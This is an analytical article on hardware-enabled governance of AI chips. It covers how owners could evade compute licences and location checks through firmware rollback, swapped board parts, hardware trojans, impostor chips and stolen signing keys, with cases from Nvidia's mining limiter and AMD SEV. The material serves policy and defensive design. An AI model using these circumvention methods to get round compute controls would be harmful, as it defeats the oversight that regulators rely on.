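# Firmware rollback, hardware trojans and counterfeit parts in governed AI systems

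## What a governed AI chip relies on outside the silicon

A governed AI chip is one whose hardware or firmware enforces or reports on rules about who may use it, where, or for how much computation. These chips are accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, usually stored in flash memory beside the chip. Interest in governing chips this way comes largely from export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced accelerators to China, and those restrictions rest on the assumption that someone can check who is using a chip after the sale and notice if it has passed through a third country. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to do either.

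An attacker who wants to escape such rules can target the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, but this usually takes a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of work on each chip. Easier attacks, which don't need a flaw in the silicon, instead target the firmware in the flash memory, the parts on the circuit board, the factories and shippers that handle the chip, or the link between a chip's identity and the physical object.

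Two designs show what an attacker could target. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide a chip that stops without a licence into three parts: the licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a signed file that allows a set amount of work. The meter counts that work, for instance in clock cycles, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory. When the allowance runs out, the throttling action shuts the chip down or slows it until the operator loads a new licence. This is called offline licensing because it doesn't need a network connection.

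A chip that answers location checks needs a network connection. Landmark servers at known places send it a challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip holds, and each server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 1,000 km away (1,500 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light). Several servers together can narrow down the region. An attacker wants a licensed chip to keep running despite the rule it enforces, but a location-checked chip only reports, so there the attacker wants a false answer with a genuine signature.

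### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over feasibility

Congress may soon require something like the location check. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a text in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition is loose enough that periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so on Rehman's reading (Rehman is not a lawyer) Commerce could meet the requirement without any governed chip. As of 5 December 2026, the Act was not law, but it was one of three chip bills on their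 way into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed all three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed and said the final text was due within days.

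The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had said otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account that the company's representatives never put anything in writing but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. This is one sponsor's recollection, but it fits with what Nvidia has built. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* describes a voluntary tool that estimates a chip's country from signed device data and network delay. The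 two sides may also mean different things by "feasible." Making a chip report its location is a modest engineering job, but making those reports reliable when the owner can modify the hardware is much harder, and Foster's account does not settle whether Nvidia had that in mind. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and it had a current operating licence, where the rules required one. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years, with physical security the hard part. It added that governments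 would still need a way to track who owns the chips and some form of inspection.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to get silicon changes into all the leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stops mattering for frontier AI, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Firmware changes and add-on parts could arrive sooner, but they depend most on what surrounds the die, so the first governed chips to reach customers may well be the most exposed to the attacks described here.

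### How the chip starts

A digital signature is a number that the manufacturer computes from a file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. Secure boot uses this check at start-up to run only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer.

Every security check starts from the root of trust, a component that nothing else checks and whose correct behaviour must be assumed. On an accelerator, it is typically a small block of the die with read-only code and some eFuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that hold keys, identities and counters. Some boards also carry an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks another chip's firmware before letting that chip start.

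A simplified start-up goes like this:

1. Power and a clock signal reach the chip, and a short program in read-only memory on the die begins to run.
2. The program reads the firmware in from the flash memory.
3. It checks the firmware's signature with the manufacturer's public key.
4. It compares the firmware's security version number, which the manufacturer raises when older releases are no longer to be trusted, with an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that can only increase.
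5. If both checks pass, the firmware takes control, checks and loads further code and, on a licensed chip, looks for a valid licence.
6. When a remote party asks, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 may run entirely on the die, but their inputs come from outside it. A signature proves who released a piece of firmware but not whether a better release has replaced it, so an old version with a known vulnerability still passes step 3. Without step 4, or with a counter that the owner can reset, that version can be installed again. The signature check also depends on steady power. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers swapping in altered firmware and disturbing the voltage during the check, which can turn a failure into a pass on an unprotected chip. Attestation proves that something holding the right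 key signed the statement, but not that the signer was the chip in the rack.

### From wafer to data centre

A foundry, TSMC in the case of Nvidia's H100, prints the circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that the factory later cuts into dies. At this stage, the governance function depends on the foundry printing what the designer sent and on nobody selling the dies that fail testing, since a reject may still work well enough for some buyers. Logic on the masks (the stencils for the circuits) appears on every die. Petrie and Aarne see this as an advantage of building governance into the die, because smugglers then cannot divert some of the chips before someone adds the governing part.

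A packaging plant next mounts the die beside stacks of memory on an interposer, a layer that connects several dies. (In attacks on circuit boards, "interposer" means a small board that an attacker places between two components to read or change the signals between them.) Signals now travel between parts that can be separated, and O'Gara and colleagues list the compute dies, the memory dies and the interposer among the places where an attacker might disassemble and reassemble an accelerator. The rules therefore depend on the package containing exactly the parts in the design.

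Key provisioning happens during testing, before or after packaging. A machine burns a unique identity and secret key into the chip's eFuses, and the manufacturer records the matching public key so that a verifier can later recognise the chip. Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, describes the H100's security as resting on keys fused at manufacture. All of a remote verifier's trust in the chip depends on this step. If the machine keeps a copy of the secret key, or an employee steals one, another device can use it to sign as the chip.

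A contract manufacturer solders the chip package to a circuit board along with voltage regulators, a clock source and the flash memory that holds the firmware. The chip depends on these parts for its power, timing and firmware. Many of them are catalogue components that anybody can buy and that contain no secrets, and a technician can replace them with common repair equipment.

The server maker then installs the accelerators alongside general-purpose processors, network cards and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that controls and updates the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. A BMC that can rewrite firmware or cycle the power could help an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a replacement BMC or network card could house the governing processor, but that part would then be the obvious one to swap out again. All location challenges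 and attestations pass through the server's network connection, so whoever runs the server can delay or drop them, but cannot forge them while the key stays secret. Engineers have begun to add protocols that let the parts of a server attest to one another, and these matter more the further a governance function spreads across the board.

During shipping, the equipment passes through distributors, freight companies and resellers, often without power. An electronic tamper sensor does not work if its battery is flat or absent, and O'Gara and colleagues even suggest powering chips continuously in transit, as shippers keep some goods cold. The rules depend on a trustworthy record from this stage of which chip went to whom and in what condition.

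Once deployed, the chip runs for some years in a building that its owner controls. The governance function depends on the owner installing updates and renewing licences, and perhaps on visits by inspectors. It also needs a working connection to the landmark servers, which is awkward for data centres that disconnect from the internet for security. The function must also keep working after repairs. One defence against swapped parts is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and will not work in a new combination. But accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that technicians routinely swap units, so honest repair shops need a procedure for pairing new parts, and dishonest ones will want to use it too.

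### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary secure boot protects an owner from outsiders. The owner of a company server wants the signature check to work, installs patches, and complains if a machine arrives with a broken seal. O'Gara and colleagues note that the users of a governed chip could themselves be the attackers. Such an owner may prefer old firmware because it has a security hole. Owners can also open the case in private, ruin a few units while practising, and take as long as they like. Games console makers have faced this problem for decades, since their customers have physical possession and some want to run copied games. Consoles are therefore a better guide to governed chips than most corporate security is.

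The security features in today's accelerators let several customers of a cloud provider share machines safely. Ansari quotes RAND's assessment that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS likewise warns that commercial versions of the technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

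How much this matters depends on who the owner is. Ansari ranks adversaries in three tiers:

| Tier | Who | Realistic attacks | What a defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting | Mostly logical: altered firmware where secure boot is weak, flaws in the licence check | Make evasion dearer than compliance |
| 2 | Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions | Selective physical attacks: voltage glitches, reading keys from power use or radio emissions | Make evasion dearer than compliance |
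| 3 | States with chip-analysis laboratories | Editing or probing the die; compromising the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The ranking is useful because it helps assess what resources tampering takes and whom that stops, instead of whether a chip is tamper-proof. It leaves out willingness to be caught, which CNAS treats separately by distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A seal that shows tampering may deter a state that wants to appear compliant, but it won't deter one that no longer cares about appearing so.

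Tier 1 also looks too mild. Ansari expects commercial actors to rely mostly on logical attacks, but O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those factories were not defeating a governance mechanism, but they do suggest that ordinary businesses can physically rework boards in volume when the profit margin is high enough.

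### Four routes that avoid the die

Running old or altered firmware is the attack that needs the least equipment. The owner either reinstalls an earlier, validly signed release with a known flaw, which is called rollback, or gets modified code past the signature check. Both methods can remove a licence requirement or corrupt an attestation. The owner can also roll back saved state. If a licensed chip stores its remaining allowance in external memory, restoring an earlier copy of that memory may recover an allowance that has been spent.

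The accelerator acts on information from the flash memory, the external root of trust, the BMC and the wires between them. An attacker can also replace one of these parts to change the information it supplies, or put an interposer on the wires to send the security chip one version of the firmware and the accelerator another. The silicon may then work exactly as designed while acting on false inputs.

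Someone with access during packaging or assembly may add a circuit that wasn't in the design. This is one form of hardware trojan, a deliberate, hidden change to hardware that usually has a trigger to activate it and a payload that does the harm. Attackers can also tamper with equipment through interdiction, which means intercepting it on its way to a buyer in order to alter it. The owner might be the victim of the tampering rather than the person responsible.

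An impostor device poses as a particular governed chip to a verifier, leaving that chip's defences untouched. O'Gara and colleagues describe a simple version for location checks, in which an owner who can read the chip's private key loads it into a second chip in a permitted country. The second chip answers the challenges while the original works elsewhere. Counterfeit parts, which misrepresent their maker, type, age, grade or authorisation, create the same problem for a buyer as an impostor does for a remote verifier.

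The cost of any of these routes depends heavily on whether the attacker must repeat the break on every chip or can transfer it to all of them. If a method costs *F* to develop and *c* to apply to one chip, the average cost over *n* chips is *F/n + c*. Once somebody has found a flaw in a signed firmware release, *c* is close to the cost of copying a file. An attacker who extracts a chip's unique key must repeat the work on the next chip, because its key is different, unless the manufacturer gave many chips the same secret.

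Ansari argues that even states could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and that their more serious option is a backdoor at the design, packaging or foundry stage that spreads through a whole production run. This seems right for work on the die, but board-level work can scale chip by chip if the chips are expensive and the labour is cheap. In a hypothetical case where a method costs $1 million to develop and $500 in labour per unit, the average cost over 10,000 accelerators is $600 each, a small sum beside hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

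An attacker does not always need to compromise every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that when rules cap how many accelerators may work together, a few compromised devices could act as bridges, passing averaged training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A licence that each chip checks for itself is less vulnerable to this, because compromising one chip removes the restrictions on that chip alone.

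If a transferable break relies on a firmware flaw, a manufacturer that learns of the flaw can fix it on every chip with a new release. This works only if owners have to install the release and cannot go back afterwards, which is why the CNAS module requires up-to-date firmware. No update can rewrite the read-only start-up code, so a flaw there will remain in chips already sold until their owners retire them.

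## Two firmware limits on Nvidia GPUs: the 2021 mining limiter and the proposed compute licence

Nvidia has already sold chips with firmware that restricted what their owners could do. In early 2021, people were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people to run a repetitive calculation that graphics processors (GPUs) do well. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers, so it made the GeForce RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at about half speed. Much less was at stake than in export control, but miners were in a similar position to the owner of a governed chip because they had the hardware and would earn more without the limit.

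### The mining limiter and the driver that removed it

On 18 February 2021 Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo tweeted that the limiter relied on "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". The driver is the software on the host computer that operates the card, and the BIOS is the card's own firmware. A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reproduces the company's admission that a developer driver, version 470.05, "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that switched the limiter off in some configurations.

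The German site HardwareLuxx tested the developer driver on an RTX 3060, and bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported the results. The card had previously reached at most 21.7 million hashes per second (a hash is one run of the mining calculation). With the driver it passed 41 million, without a change to the BIOS. In a computer with several cards, only the primary one ran at full speed, so the largest mining operations gained less.

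The driver was a real Nvidia release, so a handshake that checks only for a real Nvidia driver would accept it without any forgery. Nvidia withdrew the file, but other websites already had copies, and HotHardware found working downloads with a simple search.

Nvidia could not have achieved much more than this by withdrawing the file. Every copy of a signed release passes the signature check for as long as devices accept the key. To make a device refuse that release, the manufacturer has to change the device so that it bans the file, requires a higher minimum version, or rejects the key, which also blocks every good release signed with it. A card that a miner already owns gets such a change only if the miner installs it. Nvidia had more control over cards it had not yet sold. It eventually put an updated limiter on every RTX 30 card except the 3090, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces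 That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*.

Miners got around the updated limiter too. In August 2021 NiceHash, which makes mining software, announced a workaround that reached 70% of full speed. It later announced 100% on all the limited cards except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the full unlock on an RTX 3080 Ti, which rose from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million. This workaround came as an update to the mining program. TechPowerUp does not explain NiceHash's method, but the update probably disguised the mining. A limiter aimed at one kind of work has to recognise that work while it runs, so the program's author can try to hide it.

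In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. TechSpot reported that the group claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, including details of GPU firmware, drivers and schematics. Lapsus$ offered to sell a bypass for the limiter and threatened to publish the limiter's algorithm unless Nvidia released a firmware update that removed the limiter. That demand makes most sense if Lapsus$ had no key that could sign GPU firmware. Extortionists may not need to steal the key if they can threaten the company into signing the firmware they want.

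A week earlier, someone using the name "Sergey" had advertised a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that would supposedly remove the limiter by modifying the BIOS. Sims (2022) reports in *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* that the tool left the limiter in place and infected PowerShell, a part of Windows that runs administrative commands. Owners who wanted to remove the limit were apparently willing to run unknown firmware tools. A black market in ways to bypass compute licences would probably attract similar frauds. These would deter some buyers, but a state or a large company could test a tool first.

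### Petrie's compute licence

A compute licence would be a harsher limit, because a chip without one would do no work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it has already sold. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

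The licence is a small file with three fields: a number of clock cycles, the ID of the chip it is for, and an ID for the licence itself. A regulator signs it. Once secure boot has finished, the chip looks for a licence in its memory and checks that:

1. the chip ID in the licence matches its own;
2. the licence ID is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
3. the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
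4. the signature matches the regulator's public key, a copy of which is part of the firmware.

If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does not compute. If all four pass, it records the licence ID as used, adds the cycles to its meter and starts work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Cutting the power erases any remaining cycles. To preserve them, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

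Petrie chose clock cycles because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. Many chips also have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. Petrie points out that the licence is easier to build than the mining limiter in one respect, because it does not need to distinguish between kinds of work. An owner would therefore gain nothing by disguising a job, as NiceHash may have done.

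An owner might also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's readings, time jobs to avoid the chip's checks of the meter, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie calls meter tampering difficult to prevent in general and suggests that a chip with inconsistent readings should discard the rest of its allowance. These attacks require work on each chip, or at least knowledge of how a particular chip implements the meter.

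Using old firmware is an easier way to bypass the compute licence. Every chip shipped before the licence existed came with genuine, signed firmware that has no licence check. Driver 470.05 let owners bypass the mining limiter in the same way, but only after it was released by mistake, whereas owners of these chips already have the old firmware. The design therefore depends on making chips reject firmware they used to accept.

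### The anti-rollback counter

Suppose the chip stores a minimum *m*, and each firmware release carries a security version number *v* inside the part that the manufacturer signs, so that nobody can alter it. The rule is to accept the firmware only if *v* ≥ *m*. Nvidia has not published the details for its data-centre chips, but it has for Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and other devices. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* gives three cases:

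| Comparison | What a Jetson computer does at start-up |
|---|---|
| *v* < *m* | Stops |
| *v* = *m* | Loads the firmware |
| *v* > *m* | Loads the firmware and raises *m* to *v* |

The minimum firmware version is stored in eFuses, whose bits can't be cleared once burned. Each increase burns one more bit, and the counter's value is the number of burned bits. Ordinary binary counting wouldn't work because going from 01 to 10 would require clearing a burned bit. Jetson has 128 bits for this purpose, so it can raise the minimum 128 times.

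Jetson has too few fuses to give every piece of firmware its own counter. Instead, one signed configuration file lists the minimum version for many later components, and the fuses protect only the version of that file. To reinstall an old component, an owner would also have to reinstall an old copy of the file, which the fuses prevent. Using one file saves fuses, but the device maker has to issue a new one each time it raises a listed component's minimum version. AMD takes a different approach, described in a later section, and ties a chip's keys to its firmware version.

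Installing new firmware does not necessarily raise the minimum version the computer accepts. The minimum can rise in the factory or when a newer release first starts. On Jetson, the first start of a newer release does not raise the minimum for the configuration file unless someone has burned a separate opt-in fuse. Jetson can also hold two copies of that file, one as a backup. The minimum can then rise only as far as the lower of their version numbers, because a higher minimum could lock the computer out of its own backup.

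Nvidia's *Ratcheting* explains that the start-up software on DRIVE, the company's computers for cars, checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature before it burns a fuse. If any of these is unsuitable, the computer leaves the minimum firmware version unchanged, continues starting up and tries again next time. This makes sense in a car, where a failed burn could damage the counter and a refusal to start would strand the driver. However, the owner of a governed chip controls its power and cooling, and could keep conditions unsuitable for as long as the old firmware was useful.

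A counter also doesn't block flawed releases at or above the minimum. Suppose *m* is 5, release 6 has a bug that lets the owner skip the licence check, and release 7 fixes it. An owner can keep using release 6 by never installing release 7, or can go back to release 6 after installing release 7 unless the chip has also raised *m* to 7. If the manufacturer fixes the bug but forgets to raise the security version number, the counter can't distinguish the fixed release from the flawed one, and no chip will ever reject the flawed one. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a flawed release indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out, and concludes that manufacturers should test each release thoroughly before signing it.

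A regulator therefore needs to know *m* for each chip. An attestation that names only the running firmware isn't enough, because a chip running release 7 today may still accept release 6 tomorrow. Petrie proposes adding *m* to the chip's signed report. The number has to come from a component that the flawed firmware cannot control, or the owner could use the flaw to report a false one.

Petrie also considers how to get the update onto chips already in use. Governments could require it or make it a condition for easier approval of future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might work on a cloud company, but they would not work on someone who holds smuggled chips, never expects to deal with the manufacturer and can keep the old firmware. Firmware licensing is therefore much stronger for new chips, because the factory can install the firmware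 and burn the fuses before the sale.

### How long the fuses last

The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used. If that record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can roll it back, and signing it doesn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie prefers to record used licences in spare eFuses, as with the minimum firmware version, using one bit for each licence. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare.

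The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles. Nvidia (2022) lists a top clock speed of 1.755 GHz for the PCIe version of the H100, so 1.7 GHz is a fair figure for a busy chip. At that speed the licence lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

With 100 spare bits, the chip can use 100 licences, which would last 681 days, or about 1.9 years. After that it has nowhere to record another licence and must either stop for good or accept licences it may have already used. For the chip to last five years on 100 bits, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

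| Spare bits | Licence length for a five-year life | Cycles per licence at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 300 | 6 days | 8.9 × 10^14 |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.3 × 10^14 |

Long licences make the control slower to take effect. If a regulator finds that a company has diverted its chips and stops issuing licences, the chips keep running until their current licences run out. That could take 18 days with 100 spare bits and half a year with 10. Any licences the owner has saved would keep the chips running longer, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation that the owner has used the earlier licences before issuing more.

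The table's figures also hold only if the chip never loses power. Each restart discards the rest of the current licence and burns a bit for the next one. A chip with 18-day licences that restarts every nine days would use up its 100 bits in about two and a half years. Regular maintenance could easily cause that many restarts, so in practice the bits would run out sooner than the table shows.

Petrie's alternative needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request that contains a random number, and the owner passes the request to the regulator. The regulator signs it and sends it back, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs a new authorisation. An old authorisation does not work because it contains a different random number. However, the owner has to reach the regulator at every start. Staff at a data centre with no internet connection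 could carry the messages by hand, but a fault at the regulator's end could leave thousands of chips idle after a power cut.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) builds its whole design around such random challenges and moves the licence check from firmware into hardware. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that check licences independently, each controlling an operation essential to the chip. Petrie estimates that one circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up around 0.5% of an H100. The regulator's public key is fixed in the circuits' wiring, and installing older firmware cannot remove the check. The circuits' random numbers must be unpredictable, though, because an attacker who can force a number to repeat can reuse the licence that went with it. Petrie also describes a variant that counts licences in one-way bits instead,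 and estimates that daily licences over five years would need 2,000 bits. A purpose-built circuit could include that many, but the firmware version is limited to the bits still free on existing chips.

### How Nvidia's data-centre chips start

Petrie infers that the H100 already has the features the firmware licence needs, based on a sentence in an Nvidia product brief. According to the brief, the CEC, the board's external root of trust, checks the GPU's firmware, prevents rollback and revokes keys. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many spare one-way bits there are, or whether they are on the GPU or in the CEC. If they are in the CEC, an attacker could reach them without touching the GPU's silicon.

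More detail comes from a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* An answer there gives the order in which the parts of an H100 board start:

1. The CEC, if the board has one, starts first. It controls the flash memory, and it authenticates and loads the firmware for the next processor.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU die, starts from its own read-only code and checks the same firmware again.
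3. The GPU System Processor (GSP), also on the die, starts next. It later handles requests for attestation, and one of its isolated partitions signs the replies.
4. SEC2, another security processor on the die, comes last.

Two separate chips check the first piece of firmware. An attacker who replaces the CEC or feeds it false data still has to get past the FSP. Someone on the forum asked why Nvidia included the CEC when the FSP can do the checking. The answer was that the CEC manages updates to the flash memory and can attest to its contents without going through the server's operating system.

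The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* also describes this process, because the Linux driver takes part in it. On Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and on their Blackwell successors, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. The driver then tells the FSP where to find the next piece of firmware in the server's memory, along with a signature for it. The FSP checks the signature and runs the firmware, which then checks and loads the GSP's software.

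The server supplies this code each time the machine starts, so the owner can attempt a rollback by offering an old copy, without rewriting the flash memory. The kernel documentation describes a signature check at this step but doesn't mention a version check. There may well be one, since the documentation is a simplified guide for driver developers. If a licence check were in this later firmware, the counter would have to cover that firmware as well as the code in the flash.

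*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia intends the chips' confidential computing mode to resist. This mode hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The list excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A later section covers one of these, voltage glitching, which could make a chip skip the version comparison.

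### Firmware that cannot go back

Nvidia's support pages contain several warnings that users cannot return to older firmware, but not all of them describe a defence. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use its confidential computing features with firmware 1.8.0 or later on HGX Hopper boards, which carry several GPUs for use in a server, cannot roll back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Nvidia gives no reason there, but Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, lists a vulnerability in the same firmware up to and including 1.7.1. The matching version numbers suggest, but don't prove, that Nvidia blocked rollback to keep customers off the flawed releases. The vulnerability's severity score was only 4.2 out of 10, and there is no sign that it would help anyone escape a licence.

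Nvidia's DGX B200 server contains retimers, chips that clean up fast electrical signals as they cross a circuit board. From firmware bundle 26.07.1 onward, an attempt to return to an earlier bundle fails for the retimers, even though their firmware is the same version in both bundles. Rolling them back would therefore not reintroduce an old flaw. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the B200 calls the failure "a design limitation" and states that it is not a version mismatch. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the older DGX H100 and H200 describes the same limit from bundle 26.07.2.

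Another B200 problem looks even more like a security measure. Updating the GPU's firmware directly from a very old version to a recent one can fail with an image verification error. This happens because the format of the firmware's data changed, and installing an intermediate version first fixes it. A regulator who read only the error message might think a signature check had blocked the update.

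Writing the old firmware straight into the flash memory, without Nvidia's update tool, tests whether the chip itself blocks a rollback. A chip with an anti-rollback counter above that version will not run it at start-up. If the limit exists only in the update tool or in the format of the data, the old firmware may start normally. Nvidia's statement that a rollback is "not supported" doesn't make clear which of these applies, so anyone who plans to rely on such a limit needs to get a specification of the counter from Nvidia or try the attack.

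### Boards sold without the external chip

During a severe shortage of the CEC1712, the CEC chip that serves as the external root of trust on its Ampere generation, Nvidia began to offer six models both with and without it: the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. It described the change in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* and told customers that the root of trust inside the GPU should be sufficient for most of them.

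The boards without the CEC kept secure boot, secure firmware updates, rollback protection and the option to block updates from the server's operating system. Nvidia (2023) adds in its product brief for the A16 that the root of trust inside the GPU forgets this last setting whenever the GPU resets, so someone has to switch it on again each time. The boards lost three things:

- firmware attestation;
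- key revocation, which makes a board stop trusting a signing key;
- firmware updates that bypass the server's operating system, for example through the baseboard management controller.

Omitting the CEC to speed up delivery was probably reasonable for an ordinary company, but it would be a poor choice under a compute licence. A board without the CEC can still refuse old firmware, but it cannot give a regulator a signed statement of what it is running or of its counter's value. A regulator checking remotely could not tell an honest owner from one who has avoided raising the minimum. Hopper chips are less affected because the GPU itself can sign attestations.

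Buyers could tell the two kinds of A16 apart by the part number on the back of the board or by running a standard Nvidia tool. A regulator would need the same information for every chip it licensed. It would also have to decide in advance whether the manufacturer may ship boards without the security chip during a shortage, when there is a strong commercial reason to do so and customers have been waiting months. If the rules allow no exceptions, a shortage of a part that costs very little compared with the GPU could delay the whole product.

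### Stolen and misused signing keys

Key revocation matters because the counter does not protect against a stolen firmware key. Someone with the manufacturer's private key can remove the licence check, set the security version number as high as necessary and sign the result, and the chip would accept it as a genuine update. Petrie notes that an attacker could get the same result without stealing the key, by persuading an employee to add a backdoor or sign a modified version.

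In Petrie's 2024 design, the manufacturer's key can also override the regulator's. The chip identifies the regulator by a public key stored in the firmware, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key with their own and issue themselves licences for as long as the chips last. A regulator could therefore lose control if the manufacturer's signing key leaked, even if its own key stayed secure.

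Revoking the stolen key only partly fixes this. The manufacturer has to sign new firmware with a new key and get each chip to stop accepting the old one. As with the counter, the owner can decline the change, and an owner who has firmware signed with the stolen key has a strong reason to. Revocation would protect new chips and those of cooperative customers. A regulator could refuse licences to everyone else, but owners whose chips no longer check licences would not need them.

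Petrie suggests protecting the regulator's key by having several regulators sign each licence, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that a thief would need to steal keys from more than one of them. The 2025 design adds separate authorisation keys for different batches of chips, which limits how many chips one theft can unlock. That limit matters more in that design than in the firmware version, because nobody can replace a public key that is part of the chip's wiring. The manufacturer could also divide its own signing key between several people, which would make theft and bribery harder. But this would not have stopped Nvidia from releasing driver 470.05, because nobody noticed what was in it.

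## AMD's version-bound keys and the attacks that rolled them back

A chip can also deal with rollback by letting old firmware run but giving it a signing key that cannot pass for a newer version's key. AMD does this on its EPYC chips, which are general-purpose server processors, not AI accelerators, but the likely attacker is again the owner, here a cloud company that may want to deceive its customers.

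A cloud company can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it rents out, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts that memory with keys held by the secure processor, a small separate processor on the same die as the main processor. Before sending anything confidential, the customer asks for an attestation that the server has SEV switched on.

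### A key that lasted as long as the processor

Each first-generation EPYC processor (Naples) based its attestations on one permanent key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The secure processor derived the CEK from a secret in the eFuses, and AMD signed a certificate for the matching public key. The CEK did not depend on the firmware version. Customers could set a minimum version, but the firmware both reported its own version and enforced the minimum.

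Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, showed how an owner could exploit this. AMD had already fixed a flaw in how the secure processor checked its firmware's signatures, but Naples would still run any release with a valid signature. The researchers reinstalled a flawed release, ran their own code and copied the private keys out of three processors. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the extracted keys, and anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

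An owner could therefore downgrade a processor once, copy its key, and reinstall the fixed firmware, and the key would still be valid. A cloud company could also present that key on behalf of a different server that had no SEV. Buhren and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for faking SEV. Servers can save memory by merging identical pages that belong to different customers, but SEV prevents this, so a company that faked it could fit more customers on each server while charging them extra for the protection.

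AMD told the researchers that it could make Naples processors reject the old firmware signing key. The researchers found no sign that it had done so in ten firmware files from five motherboard makers. Even if AMD had, any CEK already extracted would have stayed valid for the life of the processor.

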